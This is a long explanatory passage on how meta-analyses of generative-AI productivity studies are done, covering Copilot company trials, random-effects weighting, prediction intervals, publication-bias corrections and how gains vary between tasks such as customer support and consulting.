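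The random-effects interval for builds is probably too narrow as well, because it treats τ as known even though τ was estimated from only two companies. Partlett and Riley, in *Random effects meta-analysis*, found by simulation that when studies differ a lot, conventional intervals need at least ten studies to be reasonably reliable. Deeks and colleagues describe an adjustment that allows for the uncertainty in τ, but with two studies it raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 12.71. The interval for builds would then run from about −380% to 490%, too wide to be useful. Deeks and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is satisfactory with two or three studies and advise reviewers to compare them. It seems better not to pool the results for builds, and to report that builds rose a little at Microsoft and nearly doubled at Accenture.

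A random-effects model also gives the published figure of 26.08% for pull requests. Q is smaller than its degrees of freedom, so the usual formula gives a negative τ², which statisticians set to zero.

Three trials are too few to establish that companies are similar, even when their results agree. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that when the estimate of τ² is zero, it is reasonable to assume that it is too low and that some differences remain. Modest differences would matter here. If the standard deviation of effects between companies (τ) were 13 points, the average would still be about 26%, but its standard error would rise from 10.3 to 13.6 and the 95% interval would include zero. The 26% is therefore statistically significant only if companies are fairly similar.

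### What a fourth company should expect

A manager at another company wants to know the effect there, not the average. The prediction interval addresses this. It is the range likely to contain the true effect in a new setting, and it is wider than the confidence interval of the average because companies differ. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed the usual formula in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009):

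pooled estimate ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here t is a multiplier from the t-distribution, used instead of 1.96 when there is little data. Its degrees of freedom are the number of studies minus two, so three trials leave one, for which t is 12.71. With τ² at zero, the interval is 26.08 ± 12.71 × 10.3, or about −105% to 157%. The lower end is impossible because the number of completed pull requests cannot fall by more than 100%.

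Nearly all of that width comes from the multiplier, and statisticians disagree about how to choose it. Mátrai and colleagues write that the rule of subtracting two has no convincing theoretical basis. Deeks and colleagues subtract one, which gives a t of 4.30. Some software uses 1.96 by default, as if τ were known exactly. Noma and Schwarzer avoid the multiplier by generating many values of τ² that are compatible with the data, drawing an average and then a new company's effect for each, and taking the middle 95% of the results. The table shows what each approach gives for the three Copilot trials.

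| Method | 95% prediction interval for a fourth company |
|---|---|
| Normal multiplier, 1.96 | 6% to 46% |
| t with two degrees of freedom, 4.30 | −18% to 70% |
| Noma and Schwarzer's method | roughly −25% to 85% |
| t with one degree of freedom, 12.71 | −105% to 157% |

The narrowest interval is the least believable because it is calculated as if τ² were known to be zero, when zero is only an estimate. The widest is too wide to be useful. The middle two seem the most sensible, and under both, a fourth company's result could be anything from a moderate loss to a rise of more than two thirds.

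Prediction intervals need caution when there are so few studies. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, found that the intervals they propose typically reach 95% coverage only with more than three studies. Deeks and colleagues encourage using prediction intervals with about five studies or more, since with fewer they can look spuriously wide or narrow. Mátrai and colleagues note that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true effects only on average, over many meta-analyses. With few studies, most intervals cover nearly all true effects and a minority cover far too few, and readers can't tell from a single published interval which kind it is.

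Cui and colleagues conclude that observing almost five thousand developers at three companies "strongly supports" the estimate's "external validity", meaning that it should hold elsewhere. The trials come much closer to ordinary work than a laboratory exercise, but for predicting the effect at a new company, the sample size that matters is the number of companies. Cui and colleagues write in their appendix that a sample of three prevents them from studying systematically why companies differ.

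### The abandoned trial and other choices

The combined estimate could have included a fourth trial, an earlier experiment that Accenture started in April 2023 but abandoned after laying off 42% of the participating developers. Cui and colleagues analysed the 204 developers who stayed. The layoffs had affected the group offered the AI tool and the control group about equally, so the groups were still comparable.

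The missing data on use were a bigger problem. Microsoft had given up on the trial and didn't log all Copilot use, so nobody knows whether people in the control group started using it before October 2023. Cui and colleagues assumed that none of them did. On that assumption, the estimated effect of Copilot was a 39.18% drop in pull requests, with a standard error of 36.78. These developers had completed about one pull request every three months, so the drop amounts to roughly one fewer per developer every seven months. In the same trial, commits rose by 43% and builds by 12%, also with very large standard errors.

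Cui and colleagues call these estimates conservative. If some of the control group used Copilot early, the real gap in use was smaller than they assumed, and dividing by too large a gap pulls the estimate towards zero. That is conservative for a positive effect, but it makes a negative effect look smaller than it is, so the missing data can't explain why the estimate is below zero.

Adding this trial to the other three lowers the pooled estimate from 26.08% to 21.34%, with a standard error of 9.92. The trial has this much effect with only 7% of the weight because its result is so far from the others. Q rises to 3.5 on 3 degrees of freedom, which is still not statistically significant, but the estimated between-trial variance, τ², is no longer zero. The simplest random-effects formula gives a τ of about 10 points and an average of 20%, with an interval that includes zero.

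Leaving the trial out is defensible, since the layoffs and missing data would have been good reasons to exclude it whatever the result. But its standard error is smaller than that of the manufacturer's trial, which Cui and colleagues included. Deeks and colleagues advise reviewers to run the analysis with and without an outlying study, and Cui and colleagues published both figures.

Other reasonable choices move the average by similar amounts:

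| Version | Average effect on pull requests (%) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 26.1 | 10.3 | 6 to 46 |
| Equal weight for each company | 33.1 | 16.1 | 2 to 65 |
| Abandoned trial added | 21.3 | 9.9 | 2 to 41 |
| Abandoned trial added, random effects | 20.1 | 11.7 | −3 to 43 |
| No extra weight on weeks with a large gap in use | 18.7 | 15.1 | −11 to 48 |
| Microsoft and Accenture only, before control groups got access | 20.2 | 14.4 | −8 to 48 |

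Every version gives a positive average, ranging from 19% to 33%, so the sign and rough size of the effect don't depend on any one of these choices. Statistical significance does depend on them, since three of the six intervals include zero.

The published number has also changed. In October 2024 slides for *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, the same researchers gave estimates of 31.87% for Microsoft, 8.69% for Accenture and 51.42% for the manufacturer. They took the simple average, 30.66%, with a standard error of 14.42. Weighting by precision would have given 11%, because Accenture, with a standard error of 4.37, would have received about 90% of the weight.

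That 11% isn't a better estimate, since the 4.37 was probably a mistake or came from a very different calculation. In the later paper, the standard error for Accenture is 18.72, which is much more plausible for about 300 developers who rarely submit pull requests. Still, precision weighting treats the standard errors as exact, so an error in one of them can distort the average as much as an error in an estimate.

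### Objections to the 26%

Cui and colleagues did not fix their analysis in advance, and the registry entry they filed after the trials lists six primary outcomes without ranking them. Researchers in that position can choose the outcome with the most favorable result, even without meaning to.

The researchers can reply that they report all the main measures of output and that pull requests didn't show the largest effect. The pooled rise was 38% for builds and only 14% for commits. If Copilot had no effect on pull requests, chance would produce a pooled estimate at least this far from zero about 1.1% of the time. Multiplying that by three, a standard and rather strict correction for testing three measures of output, gives 3.4%, still below the usual 5% threshold. This answers the worry about outcomes fairly well, but it doesn't address the decision to give extra weight to weeks with a large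 gap in Copilot use. Without that weighting, the effect could easily be zero. *Management Science*, which published the article, provides Cui and colleagues' replication files, so other researchers can test alternatives.

In *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, Demirer, one of the researchers, stressed to Walsh that the companies designed and ran the trials themselves. The companies therefore decided who took part and when to stop. Random assignment still makes the comparison within each company fair. The trials also ended early for reasons unrelated to the results, as developers at Microsoft asked for Copilot and Accenture had layoffs.

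Companies can also choose whether to share their results. If companies with disappointing trials are less willing to share them, the average of the trials researchers see will be too high. Three trials are far too few to detect this bias, though the inclusion of a negative result from Accenture is weak evidence against it.

Microsoft, which owns Copilot and employs two of the six researchers, also ran the trial that supplies 64% of the weight. However, the other four researchers work at universities, and the paper includes results unfavourable to Copilot, such as the negative trial and the fall in the share of Accenture's builds that compiled. Without Microsoft's trial, the average for the other two companies is 24%, with a standard error of 17 percentage points. So the size of the estimate doesn't depend on Microsoft's data, but without them the interval runs from −10% to 57%.

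The three companies tested an autocomplete tool from 2022 and 2023. Cui and colleagues suggest that updates during the trials may have made the effect smaller in earlier trials, such as Microsoft's, which would imply that later versions raise output more. Microsoft's estimate is higher than Accenture's, which doesn't fit this pattern, but the errors are too large to rule it out. A company could reasonably guess that a better tool will raise output by more than 26%, but it would need other evidence, because all three experiments tested the same kind of tool.

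## Combining a whole literature of studies

Three trials were too few to show how much Copilot's effect varies between companies, and all three tested the same tool. Several teams have pooled the many other studies, which cover other tools, occupations and measures of output. They use the same kind of weighted average as Cui and colleagues, but the decisions they make before and after averaging can change the pooled estimate more than any single study does. They have to decide where to search, which studies to keep, how to put seconds, commits and essay grades on one scale, and, after averaging, how to allow for unpublished results.

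Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, pooled studies of all kinds of work and found an average gain of about 17%. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled studies of programming alone and found a gain of 0.33 standard deviations (Hedges' g).

### Searching for studies and choosing which to keep

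Coupé and Wu searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "Gen AI" and "productivity", adding related terms until they found no new ones. This gave them 687 records, and they added the first 500 results from Google Scholar. They kept 30 studies from these lists and found another 15 through reference lists and social media, so a third of their sample came from outside the systematic search.

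Coupé and Wu included only studies that measured what happened when people used generative AI for real work. They left out students' course results, comparisons between people and AI working alone, and workers' own impressions of their productivity. Coding was the most common kind of work, but the sample also includes customer support, advertising, tutoring and short-story writing.

Maier and colleagues registered their plan in December 2025 and searched four databases, which returned 10,115 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 8,425 titles and abstracts. They then assessed 204 full texts and rejected 187, usually because of the study's design. Citation searches added six more studies. Of the final 23, 14 measured productivity, and the rest measured only how well students learned to program.

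Maier and colleagues rejected 29 reports that gave too little statistical detail to calculate an effect. They asked the researchers behind otherwise eligible studies for the missing details, but nobody supplied them. A pooled average therefore describes the studies that report their numbers fully, which may differ from the rest.

Like Coupé and Wu, they excluded self-reported productivity, and this probably lowers the average. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, classified 167 results from studies of AI coding assistants and found that 71% of those based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Part of the difference may come from the questionnaires, because a developer who disagrees that "my productivity is improved" could mean that it stayed the same or that it fell.

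### Putting results on one scale

Coupé and Wu converted results into percentage changes from what people achieved without AI. They could do this for 41 of their 45 studies, which gave 1,161 estimates. Percentages are easy to understand and suit counts such as issues resolved or pull requests completed.

Percentage changes don't suit ratings because they depend on where the scale starts. Suppose judges score stories from 0 to 10, and AI raises the average from 4 to 5, a 25% increase. On a scale from 1 to 11, the same improvement would be from 5 to 6, or 20%. Of the 41 studies, 25 include measures of quality, so this problem affects much of the sample.

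Hedges' g avoids it by comparing the gain with the differences between people:

g = J × (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ SD

SD is the standard deviation of the outcome, pooled over the two groups. J corrects for the overestimation of effects in small studies. It equals 1 − 3/(4df − 1), where df is the number of participants minus two, so it is 0.96 for a study of 20 people and 0.99 for a study of 95. If a lower value is better, as with minutes per task, reviewers reverse the effect's sign.

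A g of 0.33 means that the average person with AI did better than the average person without it by a third of a standard deviation, not by 33%. The percentage gain is g times the standard deviation, divided by the average without AI, and both the standard deviation and the average differ from study to study. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, AI raised the quality of work by 0.34 standard deviations, or 18%, so the standard deviation must have been about half the average. The same 0.34 would have meant 7% if the standard deviation had been a fifth of the average, and 68% if it had been twice the average.

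### How the same data give 1.5% and 17%

Coupé and Wu averaged their 1,161 percentages in five ways, then repeated each calculation with two corrections for publication bias, which the next part explains. The table gives the estimated gains in per cent, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | No correction | Straight-line correction | Squared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 26.2 (7.3) | 9.3 (10.8) | 25.0 (6.7) |
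| Common effect | 1.5 (0.1) | 1.4 (0.1) | 1.5 (0.1) |
| Random effects | 18.9 (3.3) | 7.3 (3.8) | 17.7 (3.2) |
| Three-level | 20.4 (3.5) | 8.2 (3.7) | 18.9 (3.1) |
| Three-level, correlated errors | 16.7 (2.9) | 7.4 (2.8) | 16.7 (2.8) |

The common-effect model gives only 1.5% because it weights each estimate by its precision, so a few very precise estimates dominate. Suppose 100 studies each find a gain of 20% with a standard error of 5 points, and one very large study finds 1% with a standard error of 0.1 points. The large study gets a weight of 100, and the others get 0.04 each, or 4 in total, so the pooled result is 1.7%.

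That weighting assumes one true effect, but AI is unlikely to have the same effect on advertising as on open-source code. An earlier version of *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, which covered 34 papers, gave a common-effect estimate of 1.4%. In that version, Coupé and Wu warned that a few studies can have a huge influence on this estimate.

The random-effects model weights studies more evenly. If true effects in the illustration had a standard deviation of 20 points, the large study would get about the same weight as any other, and the average would be 19.8%. With the real data, the model gives an average of 18.9%.

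It still treats the 1,161 estimates as if they came from 1,161 separate studies, when the 41 studies supplied 28 each on average. A paper that reports the same experiment in 100 ways shouldn't count 100 times. The three-level model deals with this by splitting each estimate into four parts:

estimate = overall average + study's deviation + estimate's own deviation + sampling error

Estimates from the same study share that study's deviation from the overall average, so each additional one adds less information about that average.

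In their preferred version, Coupé and Wu also assume that sampling errors within a study are correlated, because the estimates often describe the same people. If the correlation is 0.2, as they assume, 28 equally precise estimates from one study contain as much information as about four independent ones (28 ÷ (1 + 27 × 0.2) = 4.4). Coupé and Wu chose 0.2 because it usually gave the best fit according to the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity.

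The three models that let effects vary give between 17% and 20%, so choosing among them matters much less than rejecting the common-effect model.

### Studies that nobody published

Researchers are more likely to write up a statistically significant result, and journals are more likely to print it. If this happens often, the published studies overstate the effect, and no method of weighting them will fix that.

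Small studies cause most of the publication bias. Suppose AI raises output by 10% and only statistically significant gains are published. A study with a standard error of 2 points needs an estimate above about 4%, which it will nearly always get. A study with a standard error of 20 points needs an estimate above about 39%, so every such study in print would report roughly four times the true effect or more.

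Reviewers look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each estimate against its precision. Without bias, precise estimates cluster around the average and imprecise ones scatter evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. Coupé and Wu's plot has more estimates on the right, the side of large gains, than on the left.

Their two corrections both relate the size of an estimate to its standard error, and then work out what a study with a standard error of zero would find. The straight-line version, called PET, gives

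estimate = 7.4% + 1.51 × standard error

so it predicts a gain of 15% from a study with a standard error of 5 points and 22.5% from one with a standard error of 10. Its corrected average is 7.4%. The other version, called PEESE, uses the square of the standard error. Its slope is so small that a study with a standard error of 10 points should report only 0.6 points more than a perfectly precise one. The average stays at 16.7%.

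The choice between the straight-line and squared versions depends on whether AI has any effect at all. If the true effect were zero, even a precise study would need a lucky result to be significant, and the exaggeration in published estimates would rise in a straight line with the standard error. If the true effect is well above zero, precise studies get published regardless of luck and only imprecise ones exaggerate, so the exaggeration follows a curve that starts flat. The usual procedure is to fit the straight line first and switch to the squared version if the resulting average differs significantly from zero. Coupé and Wu switched because their straight-line average of 7.4%, with a standard error of 2.8 points, was significant. If the standard error had been 4 points, the average would not have been significant, and the procedure would have kept 7.4% as the final answer.

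Coupé and Wu conclude that there is little evidence that publication bias is a major factor. That seems too confident. The straight-line slope is more than five times its standard error, so noisier estimates clearly tend to be larger. The straight line also fits far better on the criterion Coupé and Wu used to choose their model (−71 against 10, where lower is better). The squared correction seems to leave 16.7% unchanged because it describes this pattern badly.

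However, the pattern could have causes other than publication bias. Small studies are often laboratory exercises, where AI may really help more. Expressing gains as percentages also creates some of the pattern, because when people achieved little without AI, the gain and its standard error are both divided by a small number and come out large. Coupé and Wu repeated their analysis with Fisher's z, a measure of correlation that doesn't need a baseline. The average was 0.109 in the best-fitting model, and the straight-line correction lowered it only to 0.093.

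The average gain in these studies was probably between 7% and 17%. This is the gain on the tasks for which people used AI, so the gain over a whole job would be smaller. The average also combines quantity and quality. With the squared correction, the average gain is 22.5% (standard error 5.2) for quantity and 8.0% (standard error 6.8) for quality. The quantity figure is closer to throughput, but the straight-line correction would probably lower it too.

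The gap between 7% and 17% matters in forecasts. Coupé and Wu point out that the economist Daron Acemoglu took an average gain of 27% from two studies, one of them the customer-support study. He multiplied it by the 57% of jobs exposed to AI to get an overall cost saving of about 15%. The same calculation gives 9.5% with a gain of 16.7%, and 4.2% with a gain of 7.4%.

### Programming studies, and what I² measures

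Maier and colleagues pooled 16 effects from 14 productivity studies with a random-effects model. The average g is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The between-study variance, τ², is 0.22, so true effects have a standard deviation of 0.47, which is larger than the average.

They give no prediction interval, but their numbers are enough to calculate one. With 16 effects the multiplier is 2.14, and the interval is

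0.33 ± 2.14 × √(0.22 + 0.13²) = 0.33 ± 1.04

or about −0.7 to +1.4. It hardly depends on the choice of multiplier, unlike the interval from three trials. If true effects follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of new settings would see programmers do worse with AI. The confidence interval, which excludes zero, gives no hint of this.

Maier and colleagues report an I², the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences between studies and not from sampling error, of 99%. The usual formula, which subtracts the degrees of freedom from Cochran's Q and divides by Q, gives 93% for their Q of 206.06 on 15 degrees of freedom.

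Both figures are arithmetically correct, but they imply different values of τ², the variance of the true effects. Maier and colleagues used the statistical package metafor, which calculates I² as τ² ÷ (τ² + typical sampling variance), with its own estimate of τ². An I² of 99% with a τ² of 0.22 requires a typical sampling variance of about 0.002. With that sampling variance, a Q of 206 corresponds to a τ² of only about 0.03, roughly an eighth as large. Q gives most weight to the largest studies, whose results are probably close together, while metafor's default method gives more influence to small studies with extreme results. The larger value seems more realistic here, since the average effect ranges from 0.01 to 0.73 between types of study.

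I² also doesn't show whether the differences between true effects are big enough to matter. If every study had a million participants, I² would be close to 100% even if those differences were tiny. The prediction interval is more useful because it is in the same units as the effect.

### Laboratory and workplace

Maier and colleagues grouped the 16 effects by setting, which accounted for about 36% of the variation between them (p = 0.005). The table shows the average effect for each setting and the features of the studies behind it.

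| Setting | Effects | Outcome | Randomised | Higher risk of bias | Average g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | time in all 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.73 |
| Enterprise | 4 | commits in 2, time in 1, lines of code in 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Open source | 5 | commits in 4, time in 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Only the laboratory average is distinguishable from zero, though the true effects in the other settings may not be zero. The enterprise average has a p-value of 0.448, which implies a standard error of about 0.25 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.7. Four effects are too few to tell whether AI does nothing for company developers or helps them nearly as much as it helps people in a laboratory.

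Maier and colleagues suggest that laboratory tasks are shorter and better defined, while real work involves old code, quality checks and coordination with colleagues. This is plausible and fits what companies have found. But all seven laboratory studies also measure time, while most of the others count commits or lines of code, which need not rise when tasks take less time. All seven also carry a higher risk of bias on the reviewers' checklists. Across the whole sample, the average effect is 0.08 in studies with a lower risk of bias and 0.50 in those with a higher risk. Every lower-risk effect comes from outside the laboratory, so nobody can tell whether the setting, the outcome measure or the quality of the study explains the difference.

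Part of the gap may also come from measuring effects in standard deviations, as g does. In a laboratory everyone does the same exercise, so results are fairly similar and the standard deviation is small. In a company, some developers complete ten times as much as others, so the standard deviation is large. If AI raised output by 26% in both places, and the standard deviation were half the average in the laboratory and 1.3 times the average in the company, g would be 0.52 in the laboratory and 0.20 in the company. Maier and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. For some studies that follow projects over time, they had to use a standard deviation that includes lasting differences between projects, which makes g smaller.

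The enterprise average of 0.19 standard deviations isn't necessarily a small gain. At Microsoft, the standard deviation of weekly pull requests across developers was larger than the mean, so a gain of 0.19 standard deviations there would be more than 19%.

Reviews that use percentages find a smaller gap between controlled and field results. *AI and jobs*, a survey of many occupations by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports gains of about 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments, with generally lower gains in natural experiments. The midpoint of the controlled range is about twice that of the field range, while Maier and colleagues' laboratory average is nearly four times their enterprise average.

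The pooled 0.33 depends heavily on how many studies of each type researchers happened to run. With τ² at 0.22, a small study with a standard error of 0.3 gets about 70% of the weight of a large one with a standard error of 0.05, so the pooled figure is close to a simple average of the 16 effects. Without the seven laboratory effects, the average would fall to about 0.09, so a company that wants to estimate the effect in companies has little reason to use the 0.33.

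The studies also measure different effects. In a laboratory, nearly everyone in the AI group uses the tool, while some workplace studies estimate only the effect of offering it. Five of the 16 effects come from studies without random assignment, all outside the laboratory. Yeverechyahu and colleagues, for example, compared open-source projects in programming languages that Copilot supported with projects in languages it didn't. Their comparison shows what happened to projects when the tool became available, whether or not a given contributor used it.

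Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between randomised and unrandomised studies (p = 0.202), but 16 effects are too few to rule one out. Coupé and Wu found that effects measured as Fisher's z averaged 0.08 higher in experiments than in other studies, though percentage gains did not differ clearly.

The three company trials by Cui and colleagues show how much a reviewer's rules can change a familiar result. Maier and colleagues used commits wherever a study reported them, so their average includes two effects on commits from these trials and leaves out the 26% rise in pull requests. The two effects must be the 18% rise at Microsoft and the 4% fall at Accenture, because only those two companies had data on commits.

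Publication bias is as hard to judge here as in the larger meta-analysis. Smaller studies report clearly larger effects (p < 0.001 on Egger's test, which also relates estimates to their standard errors). Maier and colleagues applied trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from the sparser side of the funnel plot and fills them in by mirroring studies from the other side, but it added none. They suggest that real differences between studies may explain the lopsided funnel. That could well be right, since small laboratory studies with large effects would make it lopsided, but the same pattern would appear if small laboratory studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

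### Have gains grown as the models improved?

Maier and colleagues also added the studies to the average one at a time, in order of publication from 2022 to 2025. The average settled at 0.33 and did not rise. They infer that model capability may not be the main driver of productivity gains.

A running average of study results changes slowly, so a nearly flat one doesn't show that the effect has stayed the same. If eight early effects averaged 0.3 and eight later ones averaged 0.6, the running average would finish at only 0.45, and the doubling would be hard to see.

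The year of publication is also a poor guide to the age of the tool. One study published in 2025 examined Copilot running on GPT-3. Maier and colleagues list the underlying model for 11 of the 16 effects, and nine of these involve GPT-3.5 or older models, such as the GPT-3 and Codex models behind the first versions of Copilot. The other two involve GPT-4o and a version of Claude Sonnet. The test therefore mostly compares early tools with one another.

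The type of study changed over the same years. The three earliest studies were all laboratory experiments, and three of the four from 2025 were about open-source projects, where measured effects are smallest. If better models raised the gains, this shift could have hidden the increase.

A proper test of whether newer models help more would give similar developers similar tasks with different generations of model. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, none of the studies it covers does this. Maier and colleagues' search for studies ended on 5 December 2025, so their average includes nothing from 2026 and very little about agents that carry out whole tasks. The average therefore can't show that today's tools help no more than the autocomplete of 2022.

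### Later reviews

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the largest update so far. AI agents carry out the analysis and rerun it as new papers appear. They search for studies, read them and extract the numbers. In the run of 26 October 2026, they collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People working with generative AI did better than people working alone, with an average g of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61).

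In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, a person working with the AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Employers therefore can't assume that giving workers an AI tool is the best way to use it, though those 171 comparisons may not be typical.

The estimate of 0.53 is higher than Maier and colleagues' 0.33, but it covers tasks far beyond programming and combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that putting these gains on a common scale doesn't make them equivalent in practice. Their funnel plot is lopsided in the same way as Maier and colleagues', and trim-and-fill again added no studies, but they say this cannot settle whether there is publication bias.

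They also accept only peer-reviewed papers. Eight of the 14 productivity studies in Maier and colleagues' sample were preprints at the time of their review, so AutoAnalysis would include much of the research on working developers late or never. The automated work needs more checking, too. A second AI system from a different developer reviewed 30 papers at each stage and agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions.

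Wittig and colleagues reviewed research on coding assistants and recorded only the direction of each result, rather than pooling effect sizes, because the studies measured productivity in so many ways. The 45 papers used 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it, with a typical paper using about five or six. Even for task time, researchers variously reported seconds, percentage changes and answers on a rating scale. Of the 76 results that researchers had tested statistically, 54% were positive, 32% showed no clear effect and 13% were negative.

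Counting the directions of results avoids the need for a common scale, but it ignores the size of each effect. It also treats a small study that found no effect as evidence against a gain it was too small to detect. The count does show that roughly one in eight tested results was unfavorable, which is hard to see from an average of 17% or 0.33.

These reviews share some studies, so their agreement that AI helps on average is weaker evidence than it looks. At least four of the 14 programming studies in Maier and colleagues' average, including the trials by Cui and colleagues, are also in Coupé and Wu's average.

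## How the gain differs between tasks and between workers

The pooled averages mix very different kinds of work, and there may be no occupation where the gain equals Coupé and Wu's 17%. Suppose a company's staff answer routine emails and settle disputes, and AI raises output by 40% on emails and lowers it by 10% on disputes. The average gain would be 15% in an experiment that gave equal time to both. But a department that spends 80% of its hours on disputes would gain nothing (0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0), and one that only answers emails would gain 40%.

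Researchers also tend to pick tasks that suit an experiment. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues sort tasks by how much knowledge they need, how clear the goal is, how much they depend on other tasks and how much context they require. They call a task complex if it is demanding in at least three of these ways. Over 70% of the experimental studies in their review tested simple, well-defined tasks, so their average mostly reflects simple work.

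### Results by kind of work

Outside software, the largest studies of individual output come from customer support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 agents who gave technical support to businesses while their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The employer did not assign the assistant at random, so the estimated 15% gain is reliable only if the early and late groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed a randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution.

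The table also includes randomised experiments with consultants, office workers and product teams. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group. Dillon and colleagues ran the office-work trial, and *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) covers product managers and designers.

| Work | Design | People | Result with AI |
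|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support for businesses | staged rollout, no random assignment | 5,172 agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour |
| After-sales chat at an online retailer | randomised, four weeks | 5,940 agents in their first year | chats 1.1% shorter, ratings 1.2% higher, repeat contacts unchanged |
| Consulting, 18 tasks that suited the AI model | randomised exercise | 385 consultants | 12.2% more tasks finished; 25.1% less time to reach the last one |
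| Consulting, one case that did not suit it | randomised exercise | 373 consultants | 18% to 30% less time; 19 percentage points fewer correct answers |
| Office work | randomised, six months | 7,137 workers | 1.3 fewer hours of email a week; no detected change in the amount of work |
| Product design | randomised exercise | product managers and designers | 20% less time overall; no clear saving for designers alone |

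The two customer-support results are far apart, partly because they measure different things. Alibaba's agents handle 2.7 chats at a time on average, so a shorter chat doesn't translate directly into more chats per hour. The 1.1% is also the effect of offering agents the assistant, and they used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant in every chat, instead of none, would shorten chats by 4.1%.

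Even that gain is small, partly because of how the work is structured. The assistant mainly helped agents identify the customer's problem, which took 28% less time when they used it. But this stage lasts about 36 seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes, so removing it would shorten the average chat by less than 8%. The assistant may also have offered little beyond the searchable library of standard replies that agents already had, though this is conjecture.

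Customers gave higher ratings to agents who had the assistant, but they came back with the same problem just as often. Customers made contact again within three days of nearly four in ten chats, both before and during the trial. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant helped agents communicate, while Alibaba's rules still determined which solutions they could offer. A company that tracked only ratings or only repeat contacts would have misjudged the assistant's effect.

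The consulting experiment used GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in spring 2023. Everyone first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training course. In one half of the experiment, consultants invented a new shoe and planned its launch in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 could do such work well.

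The 12.2% rise in finished tasks might have been larger, but the control group already finished 82% of the tasks, which left room for a rise of at most 21%. The time saving was not limited in this way. Reaching the last question in 25.1% less time is equivalent to finishing about 33% more tasks an hour (1/0.749), nearly three times the published gain in finished tasks.

In the office-work trial, Dillon and colleagues could measure time spent on email and meetings but not the value of what people produced. An earlier version of their study concluded that Copilot mainly affected habits that workers could change by themselves. Workers can read and write emails faster on their own, whereas shortening a meeting takes everyone's agreement. Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the quantity or mix of tasks, so the hours saved on email may have gone into the rest of the job or into shorter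 days. Workers who used Copilot did work less outside regular hours.

### What separates large gains from small or negative ones

Researchers have suggested several task features that might explain these differences, but have tested few of them directly. Comparing a support centre with a consulting firm can't isolate the effect of any one feature, because the workers, tools and measures also differ.

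The evidence is strongest that the gain depends on how standard the task is. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, participants earned $15 for each task that reached a minimum grade, plus a possible $15 bonus, so their earnings per minute count only acceptable work. AI added $0.83 a minute on ordinary analytical and writing tasks, but only $0.18 on agentic tasks, which involve several steps and the use of other software. The gain on agentic tasks is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

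This result is unusual because the researchers tested the difference between the two kinds of task as well as each gain separately. The p-value for that difference is 0.050, or 0.043 when bonuses count, so the evidence is moderate. It also applies to the models of the time, and AI systems have since become much better at multi-step work.

Workers' own reports are consistent with this. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), a staff survey on Microsoft 365 Copilot, found that people thought it most useful for clearly structured tasks with text and information. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers reported the largest time savings in problem-solving and data analysis (11.8%). For 10 of 156 tasks, they reported that AI slowed them down, mainly in physical coordination and in handling customer complaints. Since trials in customer support found gains, the slowdown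 with complaints may be due to the tool workers used. An assistant built into the chat window probably helps more than a general chatbot that workers have to consult separately.

How easily people can catch errors probably matters as much. In the other half of the consulting experiment, consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers designed and pretested the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone gave it only the instructions and documents.

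Consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and made more mistakes. Their average times and accuracy also show what would happen to a count of finished work:

| Group | Minutes per case | Correct | Cases per hour | Correct cases per hour | Wrong cases per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 | 84% | 1.59 | 1.34 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 71% | 1.94 | 1.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 and training | 26.2 | 60% | 2.29 | 1.37 | 0.92 |

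Measured by cases completed per hour, AI raised output by 22%, or by 44% with training. Correct answers per hour hardly changed, while wrong answers more than doubled in one group and almost quadrupled in the other. These errors would do little harm if a reviewer could spot them at a glance, but a consulting client may discover one only after spending money on the wrong brand.

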